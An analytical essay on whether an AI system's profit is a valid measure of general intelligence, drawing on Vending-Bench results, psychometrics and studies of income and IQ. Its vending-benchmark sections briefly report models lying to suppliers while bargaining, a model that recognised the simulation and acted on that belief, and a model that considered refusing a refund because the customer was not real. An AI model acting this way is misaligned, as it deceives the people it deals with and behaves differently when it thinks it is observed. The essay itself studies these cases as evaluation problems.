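# Whether profitability is a valid proxy for general intelligence in AI

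## The claim and what would make profit a valid proxy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad ability rather than skill at one thing. Researchers have no agreed test for it. One suggestion is to give the system some money instead of exams, let it trade or run a business, and check its balance afterwards. The question is whether that balance is good evidence of general intelligence.

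General intelligence, or generality, here means the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A narrow system does well at one kind of task but not at others. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term AGI to researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s who thought projects like Deep Blue were narrowing their field. An agent is an AI system that takes many actions in sequence toward a goal, using tools such as email, a browser or a bank account.

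Revenue is the money customers pay. Profit is what remains after costs, which for an AI system include the cost of running the model. A business can have high revenue and still lose money. For example, a shop that sells $1 million of goods and spends $1.1 million doing so loses $100,000. A profit test scores an AI system by the money it makes after costs. It uses profit as a proxy for general intelligence, which means testers measure profit in place of the intelligence they want to know about.

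### One proposal and two readings

The best-known profit test comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposes giving an AI $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail web platform. People would do little beyond approving some steps, opening the bank account and signing documents. Suleyman wrote that the test was meant to show whether the machine is "capable" of having a real effect on the world, not whether it is "intelligent as such", and he placed the systems that would pass between existing AI and AGI.

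Suleyman did not offer his test as a measure of general intelligence, and it would be unfair to refute him as if he had. But others do make that stronger claim, and his own remarks come close to it. Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that the original Turing test, in which a machine passes by conversing like a person, gives no information about long-range planning, which he called "key to human intelligence". An entrepreneurs' newsletter, Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, went further and urged readers to judge AI in dollars and cents instead of by academic benchmarks. As proof that a machine could already pass Suleyman's test, it cited a chatbot that received $50,000 in Bitcoin, promoted a joke cryptocurrency and ended up with a wallet worth over $1 million.

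Definitions of AGI also use economic language. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) discusses a threshold of $100 billion in profits as a contractual trigger for declaring AGI. The charter's definition concerns how well a system does most kinds of paid work, not how much profit it makes, so a system could meet it even if its owner gave the work away.

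The idea that profit measures generality contains two separate claims. The first is that making a profit is enough to show that a system is general, and the second is that failing to make one shows that it is not. Either could be true without the other. A system that profits without being general is a false positive, and a general system that fails to profit is a false negative. Hackaday (2023) raised both possibilities within days of the proposal, remarking that most people would fail such a test and that a spreadsheet script studying mutual funds might pass it. The script is a poor example because mutual funds do not multiply money by ten in a few months, though it would be a good one if the target were more modest.

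Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares several families of AGI definitions and acknowledges a strength of the economic family. People care about AGI largely because of what it would do to work, and an economic definition addresses that directly. The objection is that economic value is not a cognitive property. A system can displace a worker because it is cheap and runs at scale, and a system can match human thinking in areas where nobody pays for it. Aguilera Briones accepts the economic approach for forecasting effects on labour, but holds that anyone who presents it as a measurement of cognition needs to justify doing so. That justification requires a definition of generality precise enough to compare with profit.

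### Generality as a sum over environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition is based on informal ones from psychologists and AI researchers, and the paper also states it mathematically.

Their setting is a repeated exchange. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one every time. With biased coins it may be to guess none or two, and a good player will notice the bias after a while and switch. Almost any task fits this format, including running a shop. An agent's universal intelligence is then

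Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, considered as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probabilities of its next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
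- V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, averaged over all the ways the exchange could go.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the total.

Legg and Hutter apply this measure to Deep Blue. Its expected reward in chess is very high, but chess carries a small weight and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments, so its total is very low. They contrast it with a crude learner that records how much reward each action brought after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner would be hopeless at chess, yet it has higher universal intelligence because it can learn simple regularities in a vast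 number of environments.

Like a chess test, a profit test places the agent in one environment, here a web shop with profit as the reward, and estimates a single V. A test with three businesses estimates three. The weights in the formula add up to at most 1. If the shortest description of the shop, its customers and its suppliers is a thousand bits long, perfect performance there contributes at most 2^(−1000) to the total, and the formula by itself puts no constraint on the remaining terms.

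Profit is an imprecise measure of even this one term, because V is an average over everything that might have happened and a profit figure reflects only one outcome. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a less intelligent player can do better. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Players who answer "Yes" keep the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes", and the questioner, who had planned this, shoots them. A less intelligent player who never spotted the pattern might say "No" and live.

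The case against profit needs more support than this formula. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out that the weighting gives enormous influence to the simplest problems, so a business would hardly count even if performance there revealed a lot about intelligence. Nobody can compute K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the measure is a theoretical definition, unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing with finite resources can have strong ability across every computable environment, and that humans are also specialists, who mistake their own range for generality.

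These are good reasons not to use Υ as a practical measure, but they don't undermine its structure. Even if the weights were equal, or reflected what matters to people, and E were a long but finite list of tasks, generality would still be a total over many tasks, and a profit would still come from one or a few of them. Legg and Hutter accept that any practical test can only try an agent on a finite sample of environments, so relying on a sample doesn't in itself make profit a bad proxy. Its validity depends on how well the sampled tasks represent the rest.

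A defender of the profit test can reasonably answer that running a business involves many different tasks. Suleyman's agent would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. If the agent can only make money by doing all of this well, then one environment tests what would otherwise take a dozen.

The claim depends on that "if", because the reward measures only how much money came in, not how it was made. High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell securities within fractions of a second, can produce a profit without a product, supplier or advertisement. Suleyman's first version excluded this by requiring a retail platform. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes the version he posted in January 2026, which requires only that the agent "legally" turn the money into $1 million.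 That rules out theft and fraud but allows high-frequency trading.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure traits they cannot observe directly, and they judge such measurements by their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait it is said to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the idea for cases where no single outcome is an adequate criterion for the trait. The score should rise with the trait, agree with other measures of it, and not rise for other reasons.

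An example from Cronbach and Meehl shows why the last condition needs separate work. Suppose scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The questionnaire might measure anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students sweat over exams too. Cronbach and Meehl imagine further studies in which the scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The correlation with the anxiety scale fits anxiety, while the weak correlations with class and career aims make ambition an unlikely explanation. For a profit test, the equivalent of the anxiety scale result would be that agents with high profits also do well on varied, unfamiliar tasks. Profit would also have to be independent of how much money the agent started with, whether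 the market was rising, and whose customers it inherited, which would match the weak correlations.

Checks of this kind can show that an established test measures something other than its stated subject. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare AI models, and found that benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models differently. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, were closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A high BBQ accuracy score that a developer reports as evidence of low bias may therefore reflect good reasoning instead.

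*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a test can go wrong. The test can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the trait, which is the sampling problem again, or its scores can depend on things unrelated to the trait. Messick calls one version of the second problem "construct-irrelevant easiness", as when a student scores too high on a reading test because they already know the passage. The opposite is "construct-irrelevant difficulty", as when a student who knows the history but reads slowly scores too low on a history exam written in dense prose. In a profit test, a rising market creates easiness, which produces false positives, and a bank's refusal to open an account creates difficulty, which produces false negatives. A profit test's realism is most of its appeal, but it doesn't protect against these errors. Messick adds that realistic, "authentic"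 tasks are especially prone to them, because a rich context contains many clues and obstacles that the tester did not put there.

Messick also insists that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. This helps in judging Suleyman's proposal, because the same million dollars could be valid evidence that an AI can have a large effect on the economy but poor evidence that it is general. Getting past a reluctant bank is arguably part of what a test of economic effect should measure, but in a test of generality the bank's attitude is noise.

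*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to showing how economic performance compares with other measures. Zhu analyzed the public scores of 96 configurations of leading language models on twelve benchmarks. Four of these were economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools. The models' scores were strongly correlated across benchmarks, and a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind the scores, accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. The average of a model's other eleven scores, some of them economic, accounted for 77% of the variation in an economic score.

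This supports the first part of the claim, since language models that are better at job-like tasks are largely better at academic ones too. It falls well short of validating profit, because graders scored the tasks and no customer paid for the work. The general factor also tracks release date closely, so part of the agreement may only reflect newer models being better at everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found something similar on an older leaderboard, where the dominant factor appeared to stand in for model size. More importantly, every system in Zhu's sample was a language model that could at least attempt all twelve benchmarks. That excludes trading programs, which are exactly where one would look for systems that are profitable without being generally intelligent.

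### How far a profit should move an opinion

Few people would defend either reading without exceptions. A weaker, more interesting version is that making a profit makes it more likely that a system is general, and failing to make one makes it less likely. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change. It uses the starting probability that the system is general, the chance that a general system would make a profit, and the chance that a system that is not general would.

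The following numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. They also treat generality as something a system either has or lacks, although it is really a matter of degree. Say that 10% of the systems that take a profit test are general, that a general system makes a profit 60% of the time, and that any other system does so 30% of the time. Among 1,000 systems, the results look like this:

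| | Profit | No profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 general systems | 60 | 40 |
| 900 other systems | 270 | 630 |
| Share that is general | 60 of 330 (18%) | 40 of 670 (6%) |

A profit raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to about 18%, and a failure to profit lowers it to about 6%. Both results are weak evidence. General systems are twice as likely to profit as non-general systems, but non-general systems are nine times as common, so most profitable systems are not general.

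Suppose the tester closes the narrow routes to profit, for instance by banning securities trading and requiring a line of business the system has never seen, and this cuts the share of the 900 other systems that make a profit from 30% to 3%, or 27 systems. The 60 general systems still make a profit, so the probability that a profitable system is general rises to 60 in 87, or about 69%. The improvement comes entirely from removing other explanations for a profit, and it lasts only as long as developers don't start building systems to beat this particular test. This is the worry behind Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure.

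A higher profit target improves the test only if it closes narrow routes to profit, so that narrow systems' chance of success falls by a larger factor than general systems' chance. Suppose that requiring a tenfold return in a few months, instead of a small profit, divides both chances by ten, to 6% for general systems and 3% for the rest. Success still raises the probability of generality from 10% to 18%, as it did with the easier target, because only the ratio between the two chances matters. Failure now provides almost no evidence, lowering the probability only to 9.7%, because almost every system fails.

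How strongly a failure to make a profit indicates a lack of generality depends mostly on how often general systems make one. Closing the narrow routes to profit changes this little. If general systems make a profit 60% of the time and other systems 3%, a failure lowers the probability that a system is general to about 4%, compared with 6% before those routes were closed. For a failure to be close to decisive, general systems would have to make a profit nearly every time. If they did so 95% of the time and other systems 30%, a failure would lower the probability to below 1%.

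Profit in a second business can be stronger evidence of generality than profit in the first. In the earlier example, a general system had a 60% chance of profit and a narrow one had a 30% chance. Now each profitable system starts again in an unrelated trade. A general system should have about the same chance as before, so about 36 of the original 100 succeed twice. A narrow system by definition cannot carry its success over. If its chance in the new trade is 3%, about 8 of the 900 narrow systems succeed twice, and a system with two profits has about an 82% probability of being general. The second business samples another term of Legg and Hutter's sum, but its profit adds little evidence if the same trick works in both trades.

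This arithmetic doesn't show which numbers are realistic. The later sections discuss what determines how often general ability leads to a profit and how often a profit comes from something else.

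## How general ability turns into profit in simulated businesses

A profit test only works if general ability makes a profit more likely. A simulated business is a good way to check this, because the tester can give every system the same money, customers and time. A system then can't do well just because it has a rich backer or, as in a trading benchmark, because the market happened to rise. Luck still plays a part, but the tester can run the business several times and average the results.

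The best argument for the link is the defender's point that a business tests many abilities at once, so a serious weakness in one can wipe out the gains from the rest. Suppose making a profit requires getting five things right (planning, negotiation, pricing, memory and recovery from failed deliveries), and a general system gets each one right 90% of the time. If the five are independent, it gets all five right about 59% of the time. A narrow system that never fails at one but gets each of the other four right half the time succeeds about 6% of the time. With these made-up numbers, the general system is more than nine times as likely to make a profit, compared with twice as likely in the earlier example.

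A business also has no answer key that could leak into the text a model learns from, as exam questions can. For example, there is no list of correct replies to a supplier who asks too much for a crate of cola.

### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a test built on this reasoning. Andon Labs is a company that puts AI agents in charge of real and simulated businesses. Here each model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, with instructions to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. Its score is the bank balance at the end, and unsold stock counts for nothing. The work goes like this:

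1. The model searches the internet for suppliers, emails them, negotiates and places orders.
2. The goods arrive at a storage site, and the model moves them to the machine.
3. The model sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather, among other things.
4. Card payments reach the bank account within a day, but the model has to collect cash from the machine.
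5. The model pays a fee of $2 a day. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

The fee comes to $730 over the year, more than the starting money, so a model that sells nothing goes bankrupt. Andon Labs added other difficulties based on its experience with real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or agree to one deal and deliver another. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is far more text than the model can process at once, so it has tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

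In September 2026, before Andon Labs added three newer models, these were the top five. Each balance is an average over five runs.

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

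GPT-6 Astra's lead is larger than the margins of error. The ranges of the other four all overlap, so another set of runs could easily put them in a different order.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added the three newer models, with six runs each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news post.

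These balances overstate profit because they include the starting $500 and leave out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs put that cost at $810 a year for GPT-6 Astra, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting both amounts leaves profits of about $14,200 for GPT-6 Astra, $13,800 for GPT-6 Sol and $8,300 for Opus 5.5. The order stays the same, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol shrinks from about $1,100 to about $400. In a business with thinner margins, running costs could determine the ranking, and the test would then partly measure what each developer charges for its model.

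All of the top ten models in September turned $500 into more than $7,000, so the leading models now all make a profit and differ only in how much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the year, about four times Gemini 4 Carbon's balance. The estimate is weak evidence that people are better at this than models, because it is not an average of what people earned running the machine. It does show that the models' scores are nowhere near a ceiling.

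Andon Labs also fitted a straight line to the balances of the record-setting models by release date. The line rises by $822 a month and accounts for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95). At that rate, the record would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. The close fit is less impressive than it looks because records can only go up, and later models that earned less are left out.

### Which abilities the balance reflects

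The argument from many abilities assumes a model has to be good at all of them. Andon Labs found that the top models tended to share two traits. They kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, and they got good prices, either by bargaining persistently with suppliers or by finding better suppliers.

An example with invented numbers shows why supplier prices matter so much. Say a vending machine sells ten cans of cola a day at $2 each, and every 10-cent price rise loses one sale a day. A model that buys cans for $1 earns the most by charging $2, and makes $10 a day. A model that pays $1.40 earns the most by charging $2.20. It then sells eight cans and makes 80 cents on each, or $6.40 a day. The second model pays 40% more for each can and makes 36% less profit, even though both models set the best possible price.

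Two models with equal planning, pricing and memory could finish thousands of dollars apart because one bargains harder. A general system should be able to bargain, but a test whose results depend heavily on one or two abilities is closer to a test of those abilities than the five-skill calculation suggests. Some of the bargaining also consists of lying to suppliers, which is a separate problem.

The balance also depends on competition. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can undercut each other. When Andon Labs put its three newer models into four such games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, 27% less than it made alone. Grok 4.7 made 25% less and Opus 5.5 made 12% less. The models were just as capable as before, so a dollar figure means little without a comparison under the same conditions. A fixed target such as $1 million measures the market as well as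 the system.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) compared language models with programs that follow a fixed rule in a simulated labour market. Two such programs outearned one of the language models but earned less than the stronger ones. A fixed rule is about as narrow as a system can be, so income that a rule can match is no evidence of generality, though the stronger models' extra income might be.

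Comparing models with a simple script would make Vending-Bench easier to interpret. The script could ask three suppliers for quotes, buy from the cheapest, charge twice what it paid and reorder whenever stock ran low. If it finished the year with $8,000, a model's balance of $8,000 would be no evidence of general intelligence, but if it went bankrupt, even a small profit by a model would be some evidence.

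### Knowing the test

Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, recognized the simulation. According to 新智元, it recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to the price. The claim that a business has no answer key is therefore only partly true, since the model had no list of correct moves but knew how the simulated customers worked. A model that knows this can work out prices with a few experiments and some algebra, while a real shopkeeper would have to guess what kind of customers they had.

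In this case the knowledge doesn't seem to have helped. Fable 5.2 came 12th with $9,628. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customer complaints were exam questions, and it suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result. The model also bargained poorly and had trouble keeping track of things.

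Familiarity with the test may have made the score too low here, although it usually makes scores too high. Either way, the balance partly reflects what the model believes about the test. Changing the rules of demand for each new round and publishing them only afterwards would prevent models from relying on memorized details, but a model could still suspect that it is in a simulation.

### Comparing profit with other abilities

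Zhu compared graded economic tasks with other benchmarks. Vending-Bench allows a similar comparison with money as the score, though simulated money.

Testing for agreement requires a measure of how well a model does on everything else. The usual approach is to look for a general factor, for example with principal component analysis, which starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation.

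With two benchmarks put on the same scale, the first component captures (1 + r)/2 of the total variation, where r is the correlation between them (zero or positive). If the benchmarks are unrelated, the share is 50%, which is no more than either benchmark captures on its own. If r is 0.73, the share is about 87%. With twenty unrelated benchmarks, the share would be about 5%, so a much larger share means that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

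Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to a large collection of benchmarks. The first component captured about half of the variation. It gave similar positive weights to tests of science, programming, mathematics and game playing, so it is reasonable to call it general capability. Many models had not taken every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may make the scores look more uniform than they are.

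The second component was much smaller, and borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and doing multi-step office work but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Running a vending business is more like the office and computer tasks than like a physics exam. If the component is real, a model could be better at business than its general ability suggests, and its profit would overstate its ability at other tasks.

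Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale. Epoch AI works out how hard the benchmarks are by comparing the results of models that took several of them, and a model gets a higher ECI if it does better on harder benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems. The still smaller GPT-5 nano has an ECI of about 139 and scored 8% on FrontierMath.

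Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Vending-Bench 2 is not one of them, so a model's vending balance cannot have raised its ECI, and the ECI is a fair measure to compare that balance against.

The rankings by general capability and by profit differ at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts those two models at the top of the ECI, so Fable 5.2 ranks above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on general capability. But it made about $6,000 less than GPT-6 Astra and nearly $7,000 less than Gemini 4 Carbon from the vending machine. Ranking these three by profit would therefore put the most capable one last. However, one model cannot establish a correlation, and Fable 5.2's suspicions make it an odd case.

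### Newer models are better at almost everything

A broader comparison would use a rank correlation. The tester ranks the models on each of two tests and takes d, the difference between a model's two ranks. With n models and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair in a set of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small difference suggests that a test's subject doesn't matter very much, which supports inferring general ability from a single test, including a profit test.

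Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, though, and a correlation based on so few is fragile. If two tests agree perfectly on five models, swapping the best and worst models on one test lowers the correlation from 1 to −0.6.

Release dates cause a bigger problem, as they did in Zhu's data. Newer models can score higher on two tests even if the tests measure different abilities. Here is an invented example with six models, two from each year.

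| Model | Year | Rank on test A | Rank on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 2026 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2025 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2025 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2024 | 5 | 6 |
| A | 2024 | 6 | 5 |

The two tests rank every pair of models from the same year in opposite orders. But each model's rank differs by only one place between the tests (d is 1 or −1), so Σd² is 6 and the rank correlation is 0.83, higher than Epoch AI's median. Someone choosing between models E and F could not use test A to tell which would do better on test B.

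Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so their ranking could more easily differ from one test to another.

The vending results have the same problem. Putting the figures from the leaderboard and the later tests in version order gives this picture:

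| Model line | Final balances, oldest version first |
|---|---|
| GPT | 5.5: $7,524; 5.6 Sol: $9,619; 6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |
| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |
| Claude Fable | 5.1: $5,422; 5.2: $9,628 |
| GLM (Chinese) | 5.2: $8,314; 5.3: $8,164 |

The newer model made more money than its predecessor in eight of the ten version changes. Grok, for example, went from losing most of its $500 to making over $10,000. The two declines, in Opus and GLM, are small enough to be chance. We would expect this pattern if profit followed general ability, but also if developers had improved general ability and business skills separately over the same months.

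Comparing models of similar age removes most of this effect. The three models that Andon Labs tested together in September 2026 finished more than $5,000 apart, so real differences remain among models of roughly equal age. If models with higher ECI scores consistently earned more within such groups, that would be much stronger evidence for profit as a proxy than a correlation across several years. Fable 5.2 is a counterexample to that pattern.

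### One ability or separate training

Even a strong correlation among models of the same age would not show what causes it. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

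Profit is better evidence of general intelligence if a model's skills come from a shared underlying ability than if developers train each skill separately. In the first case, a model that runs a business well can probably do other things well, including things nobody trained it for. In the second, the profit shows that the developer trained the model to run businesses. The model may have other skills because the developer worked on those too, but a model from a developer with different priorities could make the same profit without them.

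Developers train models heavily on long programming tasks. In his talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) treats the benchmark as mainly a test, now, of whether the resulting skills carry over to something different, like running a business. If they do, a vending profit is evidence of generality in the sense that matters, because the model has succeeded outside its training.

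Petersson's own example, however, suggests that profit may depend on specialized training. Claude Opus 4.8 did so much worse than Opus 4.7 that the team suspected the benchmark was broken. They then read Anthropic's documentation for the new model and, by Petersson's account, learned that Anthropic had dropped a part of the training meant to develop business skills. Nobody has separated the effect of that change from the effects of other changes between the two versions, so it may not be the cause. If it is, much of Opus 4.7's balance came from specialized practice, and Opus 4.8's general ability did not make up for losing it.

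A profit from a model with no business training is better evidence of generality than the same profit from a model with a lot of it, but outsiders rarely know how much a model has had. Testers could reduce this problem by giving every model the same amount of practice before the scored runs, so that the developer's earlier choices mattered less. However, the test would then measure how well models learn a business, and it would lose some of the benefit of using an unfamiliar one. Using a new kind of business each time would preserve that benefit for longer.

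### What simulated customers leave out

The programmer of a simulation decides in advance what customers respond to, such as price and weather in Vending-Bench. Real customers also respond to things the programmer didn't think of, and they make requests that no programmer would have scripted. Petersson describes a Stockholm café that Andon Labs had Google's Gemini run, where Gemini agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. Simulated customers test an agent's resistance to such requests only if someone has programmed them to make them.

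An agent can also make different decisions when the people it deals with aren't real. Petersson reports that in one simulated run, a Fable model considered refusing a refund for a defective item because the customer wasn't real and couldn't be harmed. The money saved by refusing wouldn't be evidence of how the model would treat a real customer, or of whether that customer would come back.

As a remedy, Andon Labs proposes copying a real business at some moment, including everything the agent has written and received so far, and simulating what happens next. The tester can then repeat the same decision many times. Petersson says agents show much less sign of suspecting a simulation under this method, especially in the first few exchanges. It works well for studying a single decision but is less useful for measuring a year's profit, because everything after the copy again depends on simulated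 customers.

Only real sales can measure actual profit, and so far the results look very different from those in simulation. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google start businesses and sell to the public, and in early December 2026 all 15 listed businesses were losing money. The leading models nearly always make a profit in the simulation, so a loss there is good evidence that a model is weak. A loss with real customers is much weaker evidence when the leading developers' models all lose money, because even a very capable model would probably have lost money too.

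## Intelligence and income in people

The belief that making money takes intelligence comes from experience with people, and it is also easiest to check in people. Psychologists and armies have given intelligence tests to hundreds of thousands of young people whose later incomes are on record. Because these people were tested years before they earned those incomes, the incomes cannot have raised their scores.

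### A correlation of 0.2

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) reprints Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies. It included only studies that measured success at least three years after intelligence. Across 31 samples with 58,758 people, intelligence and income correlated at 0.20 after a correction for measurement error. The correlation was 0.23 in the 15 samples best suited to the question, where people took the test before age 19 and researchers recorded their income after age 29.

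The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for. With a correlation of 0.2 between intelligence and income, differences in intelligence account for 4% of the variation in income (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

A link this weak is of little use for judging one person's intelligence from their income. If both measures followed a bell curve, which real incomes do only after some rescaling, the higher earner of two people picked at random would also be the more intelligent 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A person who earns more than about 98% of the population would have an expected IQ of 106, where 100 is average, but 95% of people at that income would fall anywhere from 77 to 135.

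A weak correlation can still produce large differences between group averages. Jay Zagorsky of Ohio State University studied 7,403 Americans from a long-running national survey. *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (Ohio State University, 2007) reports that people with an IQ of 130 earned between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people with an IQ of 100. *Smart and rich?*, a Macmillan textbook figure based on the study, puts the correlation at 0.30, which is higher than Strenze's average but still leaves 91% of the variation in income unexplained.

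Intelligence also predicts income less well than it predicts education, occupational status or job performance, though some outcomes are harder still to predict. Strenze collected results from many meta-analyses, including these:

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 31% |
| Job performance, rated by supervisors | 0.53 | 28% |
| Occupational status | 0.43 | 18% |
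| Job performance, judged on a sample of work | 0.38 | 14% |
| Income | 0.20 | 4% |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 0.5% |

Intelligence is much more closely related to how well people do a job than to how much money they make. This favours tests that grade an AI system's work over tests that count its profit. The negotiation figure is less certain because it comes from only 862 people. But bargaining was one of the main things that set the top models apart in the vending-machine results, and if it is as weakly related to general intelligence in AI systems as it seems to be in people, a business that rewards hard bargaining is a poor test of general intelligence.

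Parental income and intelligence predict a person's income equally well, each with a correlation of 0.20. Critics of intelligence testing have argued that having rich parents explains both high scores and high incomes. Strenze rejects this as a full explanation because intelligence still predicts success among people from similar families, though family background also predicts success among people with similar scores. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to family background is the money and contacts its owner provides. Differences in these could lead two equally capable agents to earn very different amounts.

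The correlation between intelligence and income also increased with age. It was close to zero for people aged 20 to 24 and 0.27 for those aged 30 to 34, probably partly because many able people spend their early twenties studying while others are already earning. A profit test that lasts a few months is similarly biased against strategies that cost money first and pay off later.

### Income and wealth

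A profit test usually measures a final bank balance, which is more like a person's wealth than their salary. Zagorsky found no strong relationship between intelligence and wealth. People with higher IQ scores earned more but were not noticeably wealthier than lower scorers in similar circumstances. Even among people with an IQ above 125, 6% had reached the limit on a credit card and 11% had missed payments.

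This result seems to count against the profit test, but I would not give it much weight, because it is better evidence against judging people by their wealth than against judging AI agents by theirs. Zagorsky could not explain the gap between income and wealth from his data, but he suggested that people with high IQs save less of what they earn. An AI agent has no family or personal expenses, so its balance should follow its earnings more closely than a person's does.

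### The highest earners

A defender of the proxy could accept all this and still argue that perhaps only the very able earn the highest incomes, even if people earn decent salaries for many reasons. Suleyman's target of turning $100,000 into $1 million seems to rely on a similar intuition.

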